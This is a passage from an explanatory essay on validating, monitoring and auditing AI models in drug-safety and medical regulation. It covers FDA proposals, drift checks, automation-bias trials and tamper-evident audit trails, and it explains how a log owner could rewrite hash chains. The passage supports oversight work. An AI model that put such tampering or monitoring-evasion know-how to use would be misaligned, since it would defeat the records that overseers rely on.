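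Medical benchmarks can miss dangerous faults too, as they did in Alber and colleagues' experiment with planted misinformation. Test results from one site may poorly predict how a model performs at another, as the case of the European company's risk-rating tool suggests.

### What a test result can justify

Mukundan and colleagues argue that regulators should ask whether the evidence supports the particular claim on which somebody will act, and that accuracy alone can't settle this. Reliability isn't enough either. A labeller that gives every overnight admission the same wrong label is perfectly consistent. They divide the question into three kinds of validity, which one can apply to the labeller as follows:

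| Validity | Question | How the labeller could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the output mean what people take it to mean? | It predicts which queue staff used to choose, not legal seriousness |
| Internal | Does the evidence support that interpretation in the setting tested? | It did well because staff had typed "urgent" on the test reports |
| External | Does the evidence carry over to the people and conditions of actual use? | The company tested it on doctors' letters and uses it on patients' messages |

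They also give a mathematical reason why more data may not help. Let *o* stand for what people can observe and *z* for something hidden that they want to know:

> p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) is the pattern in the observations, and q(z | o) is an assumption about how the hidden variable z relates to them. Different choices of q can give very different accounts of z while predicting the same observations, so the observations alone aren't enough to determine which account is right.

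Suppose the company receives 40 reports of falls. Patients may have had 400 falls and reported one in ten, or they may have had 80 and reported half. Nobody could tell which from a labeller that classified all 40 correctly, a full account of its calculation, or more reports of the same kind. The company would need different evidence, such as a study that follows a known group of patients and counts every fall.

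Access to the labeller's parameters or attribution scores can help people understand how it classified a report as "serious", but explaining the model can't make a count of serious reports a measure of how dangerous the tablets are.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each claim with important consequences. It would set out the evidence, the limits of permitted use, and who can suspend it. If the evidence supports only a narrow use, the institution could rely on the model only for that use. If new evidence contradicts the claim, the institution would have to stop relying on the model and reconsider past decisions.

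They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this improves decisions, and they warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. Their criticism is also stronger for some uses than for others. In their main example, an employer treats a prediction of how long people stay in a job as a measure of diligence, which is vague and hard to observe. "Serious", however, has a legal definition that experts can apply to a report, so the labeller's construct validity is easier to establish, as long as the company uses the label only for sorting.

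### Testing people and the model together

If the labeller works as a second reader, its miss rate can differ from that of the whole process. A staff member may correct its mistakes, but may also be misled by them or ignore a correct label. The FDA therefore asks sponsors to evaluate the "human-AI team" when a person is involved.

The company could give the same reports to two groups of staff, one working alone and one with the labeller, and compare how many serious cases each group misses. Suppose staff alone miss 5% and the company hopes the labeller will reduce this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it needs about 590 serious reports, so around 5,900 reports in all, by a standard approximation that treats the two groups' results as independent. This is more work than testing the labeller alone, but it measures whether staff miss fewer serious cases when they use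 the labeller.

A study of medical advice shows how far the two kinds of test can differ. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people, whom they randomly assigned to use either a language model or their usual resources. They registered the study in advance.

The models performed strongly when the researchers tested them alone, but Mukundan and colleagues report that people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in what they chose to do next. Some participants gave the model incomplete information, some models misinterpreted the information they received, and participants did not consistently follow relevant recommendations.

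The participants were members of the public, so the study doesn't show how well trained drug-safety staff would do with the labeller. But it is strong evidence that a supplier can't predict how well people will do with a model from the model's score alone. A test that supplies all the relevant facts doesn't test the ability to ask for them.

Checking the advice itself is still necessary. In another 2026 study, Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to four public chatbots, and physicians led the assessment of the 888 answers. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe. The study doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday use and can't show how many patients would have followed the unsafe advice.

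When a trial shows that people achieve better outcomes with a model, nobody needs to explain the model's calculation to accept that result. But the result applies to the combination of people, model and working conditions in the trial. If expert staff corrected many of the model's mistakes, the trial doesn't support using the model on its own.

### Examining a device like a doctor

The labeller has two possible outputs, so the company can count its mistakes. A device that talks to patients can produce almost any text, and the FDA's device centre doubts in its discussion paper that the usual testing will work for such devices. It explains that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for testing a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

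The device centre is considering a competency-based approach instead, modelled loosely on how authorities assess doctors. Nobody tests a doctor on every case she might meet. Examiners test her knowledge and reasoning, and supervisors watch her work. For a device, the maker would first run benchmark tests in up to four areas:

| Area | Examples of what the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, expressing uncertainty |
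| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, asking for missing information, calculating doses |
| Generalisability | Repeated runs, reworded questions, different dialects and groups of patients |
| Agentic competence, for devices that carry out tasks in several steps | Noticing errors in other software, asking a person before taking an irreversible step |

The maker would test the finished device, since its prompts, retrieval, safeguards and screen design can all affect performance. The maker would set the test methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and the experts who judged the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

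Innolitics reports that the FDA would apply the same standard of independence to a language model used as a judge. Innolitics has promoted using such judges since 2024 because they could save a lot of expert time. But the choice of judge can affect the result. When Windisch and colleagues had three models judge the same set of labels and quotations, the share accepted varied by up to 11 percentage points between models.

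The maker would then confirm the results in clinical or realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five ways to do this, in order of increasing rigour: tests on past patients' data, shadow deployment, conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' assessments of real cases, and a study that follows patients forward in time. Low-risk devices might not need the last.

A correct answer is harder to define when two good doctors might word their advice differently. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It also asks whether to compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be none. A device could look good compared with that care and bad compared with the panel, so the choice of comparison could decide whether it reaches patients.

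The comparison with doctors has a weakness. Examiners can expect a doctor who answers a question correctly to answer a reworded version correctly too, but studies of paraphrased questions show that this assumption is less safe for language models. The FDA's proposed rewording tests and its clinical confirmation step partly address this, but no set of benchmark questions can cover every way patients describe their symptoms.

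Lawyers have raised other objections. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach would almost certainly require changes to the law. Brigid Bondoc warns that a state might treat the device's work as the practice of medicine while the FDA regulates the product as a device (summarised in Morrison Foerster, 2026). Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk, or how those levels correspond to existing medical device classes.

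There is little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics names one device, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a language model that handles the conversation around a fixed protocol. According to Mondaq, the FDA also gave its breakthrough designation in 2026 to at least two tools that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays. That designation speeds up development and review but doesn't allow a company to sell the device.

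The most contentious question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if its maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells this kind of testing and regulatory work.

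Monitoring can find faults that a small study misses, but patients may suffer harm first. Suppose a device makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 uses and patients use it 10,000 times a month. If clinicians review 200 randomly chosen conversations a month, they have an 18% chance each month of seeing such a mistake. On average it would take them five or six months to find one, and by then the device would have made more than 50 such mistakes.

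### Monitoring the labeller and testing it again

In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends monitoring a model's performance for as long as it is in use; how often depends on the risk. The FDA's main example is manufacturing, but it says such maintenance may also matter after a drug goes on sale, when the labeller would be at work.

The company can start by running each of its 300 serious test reports five times. If the labeller marks a report "serious" four times and "not serious" once, a single run could easily have missed the inconsistency. Even if none of the 1,500 runs produces a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate for new reports is still about 1%, because the labeller has been tested on only 300 different reports.

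The company should also edit the reports in ways that ought not to change the label. It can replace "admitted to hospital" with "they kept me in", add spelling mistakes, or move the admission from the first sentence to the last. If the label changes, staff can check whether the model has the same weakness with real reports.

After launch, the same 300 reports can be rerun to detect changes in the model. A supplier may update a rented model without telling its customers, or a company may switch to a new version because the supplier has withdrawn the old one. If the labeller missed none of the 300 before an update and the new model misses 2% of serious cases, the chance of at least one miss in a rerun is above 99%. In 2024 Innolitics proposed running a similar test every night. The FDA now asks how device makers should detect and respond to suppliers' changes, and mentions contracts and technical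 controls as possibilities.

The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan for changes that a device maker plans itself. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker can then make certain changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Such a plan helps less if the supplier changes the model without warning.

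The company has to check new reports to detect drift. Rerunning old ones can't reveal it, because they don't change. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each month, 100 of them serious, and a pharmacist reads 200 random reports from the slow queue. If the labeller misses 10% of serious cases, she has about a 92% chance of finding at least one missed case. If it misses 1%, her chance is about 22%. This monthly check can catch a large deterioration quickly but may take much longer to catch a small one.

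Tracking the share of reports that the labeller marks "serious" takes less work. If it usually marks 100 of 1,000 monthly reports, a count below 70 or above 130 would be very unlikely by chance. An unusual count might come from a new side effect rather than a fault in the labeller, so someone should read the reports before changing anything. A normal count doesn't rule out a fault, because false alarms can offset missed cases.

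In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on what should trigger a reassessment of AI-enabled devices, according to Mondaq (2025). For the labeller, reasonable triggers would be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Run the full test on fresh reports before using the new version |
| The company changes the prompt, the safety manual or the search software | Rerun the 300 reports, and run the full test if any label gets worse |
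| Reports start to arrive from a new app, country or language | Test a separate sample from that source |
| The legal definition of "serious" changes | Have experts relabel the test reports, then run the full test |
| Staff begin to use the labels differently | Assess the risk again and test staff and labeller together |
| A monthly check finds a missed serious case | Search for similar cases and decide whether to suspend the labeller |

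The company should write these triggers down before launch and name the person who can suspend the labeller. It should also store the model version with every label. If the monthly check finds an overnight admission in the slow queue, staff can find the other reports that the same version labelled and reread them, starting with those that mention a hospital.

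## Relying on a model that cannot be fully explained

Even if the labeller passes its test and the monthly checks find nothing wrong, the company still can't explain why a particular report got its label. Some researchers would reject the labeller for that reason, while others think good test results are enough. Lawyers add that some decisions carry a duty to give reasons, which no test result can meet.

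### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rest on models simple enough for people to follow, such as a pencil-and-paper risk score. She distrusts explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that always agreed with the model would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong for some inputs, and readers can't tell which ones.

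Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. Rudin holds that an opaque model is often no more accurate than a simple one when the data are a table of meaningful facts.

A side-effect report is free text, so somebody has to extract the facts before a simple rule can use them. The company could automate this by giving every word a fixed number of points, fitted to old reports. Anyone could check the score. But "hospital" would get the same points in "admitted to hospital" as in "visiting her sister in hospital", and "they kept me in" would get almost none. Giving points to whole phrases would fix some of these mistakes, but an auditor could hardly read a list of 50,000 phrases.

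It is not yet known how much accuracy a readable model would lose on side-effect reports, but the company can find out by running a word score on the 3,000 reports from its shadow deployment. Suppose the word score misses 24 of the 300 serious reports and the labeller misses three. If 1,000 serious reports arrive each year, the word score would put about 80 in the slow queue and the labeller about ten. Seventy more late reports a year is a lot to accept for a model that people can read. If the word score missed only five of the 300, the difference would be about seven reports a year, and Rudin's advice would be hard to reject.

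The company shouldn't assume that the language model will do better in this comparison. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank people for homelessness services. The rankings had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with the points systems that officials use, and they failed to reproduce caseworkers' actual decisions. The points systems and the caseworkers may themselves be wrong, and nobody had adapted the models to the task. Still, an agency that replaced its points system with such a model would lose a readable rule, with no evidence that the model ranks people better.

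The company can still follow Rudin's advice for part of the task by using the language model only to fill in the form and having ordinary code apply the legal definition.

### Performance instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Researchers discovered how aspirin relieves pain only after doctors had prescribed it for about 70 years, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were justified in using both drugs because there was evidence that they worked.

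A convincing explanation can even mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often precede sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs that suppress them, to prevent such deaths. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply similar reasoning to medical AI in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They argue that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions, and that thorough validation protects patients better. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that people may trust a process that reliably gives correct results, even if they can't see inside it. Evidence of reliability can include validation, robustness tests,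 expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures. They add that an output's reliability doesn't settle what a doctor should do with it.

However, a test justifies relying on a model only for cases like those tested. Drug regulators have the same problem. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. Regulators therefore approve a drug for stated uses and afterwards collect the side-effect reports that the labeller processes.

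But pharmacologists can use what they know about a drug to predict its effects in untested cases. If they know that grapefruit juice blocks the enzyme that breaks down the drug, they can predict that the juice will raise the amount of the drug in the blood, even if no trial tested the combination. Nobody can make a comparable prediction about the labeller from its parameters. A drug's molecule also stays the same after the trial, whereas a supplier can replace a rented model.

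Test results can therefore justify using the labeller on the kinds of reports in the test, as long as there is a way to catch other kinds. Software can detect reports in a new language or from a new app and send them to a person. It probably won't flag a report in which a daughter writes that her mother is "back in her own bed at last". If the labeller misses the hospital stay those words imply, only someone who reads the report will find it.

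### Decisions that require reasons

A person refused a building permit may want to know why, and being told that the system is right 99% of the time would not explain the refusal. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Pesch, 2025) examines what the law requires when a language model drafts such a decision. In the EU, authorities generally have to give reasons so that the people affected can understand and challenge their decisions and courts can review them. The reasons must include the relevant facts, the legal rules and the considerations that decided the case.

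Suppose a model drafts a refusal because the planned house would stand too close to the boundary. Even if the measurement is correct and the refusal lawful, the model may have produced it because the authority had often turned down applicants from the same street. Tests of models' stated reasoning support this worry. Pesch concludes that if the authority issues the draft without meaningful human involvement, the written reasons don't fulfil its duty to give reasons, because they don't reveal which factors mattered.

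She answers differently when an official checks the draft and adopts its reasons, even without changing a word. The reasons then belong to the official, and a court can assess them without knowing how the model works. This argument is convincing up to a point. Officials' stated reasons may not match their private motives either, and courts deal with this by asking whether the stated reasons support the decision.

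Adopting a model's reasons works less well when the law allows more than one outcome. Suppose two applicants submit nearly identical plans, and the authority could lawfully approve or refuse either. The model drafts an approval for the applicant with a German name and a refusal for the one with an Arabic name. An official who sees one file at a time could honestly adopt the reasons in both, and neither file alone would show the unequal treatment. Pesch suggests testing for such bias by giving the model the same application several times, changing only details such as the name.

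The duty to give reasons hardly affects the labeller, because its label does not determine the 71-year-old's rights. If a regulator later withdrew the tablets, it would owe their manufacturer reasons, but it could cite the hospital admissions in the reports without explaining how a model had sorted those reports.

### When professionals receive wrong advice

Relying on an opaque model depends largely on a person checking it. Pesch thinks officials could probably find and correct all the errors in a draft. Wood and Rebera also rely on people, arguing that users with good judgement and a basic knowledge of an opaque system can use it responsibly. In their example, security software flags a man as a threat, but a guard sees on video that he is unarmed. The guard can catch the error because the video is independent evidence. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that a supervisor may also be unable to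 follow every step, or may trust the machine too much (automation bias).

Randomised trials with doctors have measured automation bias by planting errors in a model's advice. In a trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered under the title *Trust or Verify?*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

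*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, they lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. Doctors could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

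The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show whether doctors would do better on their own. It does show that training and a free choice didn't protect them from wrong advice. Experience may not fully protect them either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

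The form of the advice also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from text and scans. The errors were GPT-4's own:

| Output shown | Accuracy compared with working alone | Followed wrong diagnoses | Followed correct diagnoses |
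|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The table only partly supports this, because radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation as when they saw step-by-step reasoning. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%), which would be surprising if they were checking the reasoning carefully.

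GPT-4 made between four and seven mistakes in 20 cases in each format, and the mistakes differed between formats, so the results are not directly comparable. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, because the radiologists overruled some of its correct diagnoses as well as its mistakes. The labeller's reviewers could do the same. Suppose the labeller gets 990 of 1,000 serious reports right, and staff overrule it as often as the radiologists with step-by-step reasoning overruled GPT-4. They would correct seven of its ten mistakes but change between 60 and 90 correct labels to "not serious". Staff should do far better, because sorting reports is much easier than reading scans. But the company needs to measure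 how often they overrule correct labels as well as how often they correct mistakes, because when a model is very accurate, even a few unnecessary changes can outweigh the corrections.

Citations may make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model. When the model correctly contradicted a doctor, a supporting citation raised the share who accepted the correction from 34% to 77%. When it wrongly contradicted a doctor, a citation cut the share who kept the right answer from 92% to 35%. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, a company that adds quotations to its labels to make them easier to check should test whether staff use the quotations to check the labels or merely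 find them reassuring.

Human review catches errors in some settings. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* states that cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations, and that doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. Because the cardiologists reported the hallucinations themselves, the 6.5% excludes any they missed.

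*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of diagnostic help have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. This makes them weaker evidence about a doctor's daily work, but reading a short written case is close to what the labeller's reviewers do.

### Designs that reduce over-reliance

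*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), by the same team as the trial in Pakistan, describes a randomised trial of a remedy with 72 doctors trained in AI. Each doctor received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three models from different families supplied the ratings, and the software averaged them.

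The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light. For the labeller, the company could have three other models rate each label and show staff a red light when the average rating is low. The light depends on those models detecting the error. If they and the labeller all treat "feels fine" as a sign of a minor event, the 71-year-old's report will get a wrong label and a green light.

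Using the labeller as a second reader is a simpler protection, because staff can't copy a mistake they haven't seen. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped little once doctors had formed their own view. That matters less here, because a colleague, not the first reader, settles each disagreement.

### Whether staff can verify Elsa's work

The trials give reason to doubt that FDA staff verify Elsa's work as thoroughly as the agency suggested when it announced version 4.0. The doctors in Pakistan could also verify what they read, and knew they should. The announcement includes no figures on how often staff catch Elsa's errors.

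Checking Elsa may be harder than checking a diagnosis. Suppose it summarises 300 adverse event reports and leaves out the only fatal one. A reviewer who reads all 300 at two minutes each needs ten hours, so the summary saves her little time. If she reads a random 30, she has a 10% chance of finding the fatal one. According to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Version 4.0 of Elsa gives reviewers more to verify, since it also drafts documents, analyses data and converts scanned pages into text.

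None of these trials involved FDA reviewers, who may be more careful and have more time than doctors in an experiment. The agency could test its reviewers by planting known errors in copies of Elsa's summaries and counting how many they catch. Its REN Bench framework doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors, because it tests the model's outputs.

### What an audit trail must record

When a wrong label gets past its reviewer, an inspector will want to know how. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an audit trail as a chronological record of technical events and human decisions in which later changes are detectable. It should cover a model's whole history, from its training data to its updates. To reconstruct one label, the company would need at least these entries:

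| Record | Example for the 71-year-old's report | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's version and the company's fine-tuning run | Which model produced the label |
| Prompt | The instruction, the legal definition and the report as received | What text the model was given |
| Retrieved documents | Section 4 of the safety manual, second edition | Whether the rules were current |
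| Settings | Temperature zero, and any random number used | Whether someone can repeat the run |
| Output | "Not serious", with the quotation "feels fine" | What the reviewer saw |
| Human edits | Who opened the report, when, and what they changed | Whether the reviewer intervened |
| Approvals | Who allowed this version to label patients' reports | Whether the company had authorised this use |

Approvals are easy to lose because they are often kept in emails, while software logs the technical events. Ojewale and colleagues therefore record approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them in the same trail as the technical events.

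To reveal tampering, their software gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint:

> fingerprint of entry n = hash(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

If someone later changes "not serious" to "serious" in entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. But a company that controls the whole log could change the entry and recalculate every fingerprint from that entry on. It could also delete the latest entries without breaking the chain. Regularly lodging the newest fingerprint with an outside party would expose both kinds of tampering, as long as the company had already lodged one after the affected entry was made. Ojewale and colleagues allow for such outside timestamps, as well as digital signatures.

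Privacy is a reason to keep less in the logs. Ojewale and colleagues prefer logs that hold fingerprints and summaries instead of patients' words. But nobody can recover a report from its fingerprint, so a company that kept only fingerprints could not reconstruct the decision. It should store the full text separately, under stricter access rules, and use the fingerprint to prove that the text hasn't changed. If the company rents its model and the supplier has withdrawn the version named in the audit trail, the inspector can read the inputs and outputs but can't run that version again.

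The record of human edits can also show whether reviewers are really checking the model's output. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose clinicians use a model to draft visit notes. After some patients' follow-up care is delayed, investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal changes. Suppose the labeller's reviewers approved every one of 2,000 labels, and an independent check finds that 1% were wrong. The reviewers missed about 20 mistakes and corrected none, so the company can't claim that review makes the labeller safer.

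So far, the evidence shows only that audit trails can be built. Ojewale and colleagues have published working software but leave it to future studies to test whether a trail changes how people behave.

A trail provides "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation", as they put it. For the 71-year-old's report, it could prove that the prompt included an outdated edition of the safety manual, that the model output "not serious", and that a named member of staff approved the label four seconds later. It couldn't prove that the outdated edition caused the label, since the model might have given the same answer with the current one. But if the model is still available, the inspector can replace the old edition in the stored prompt with the current one and run the prompt again.
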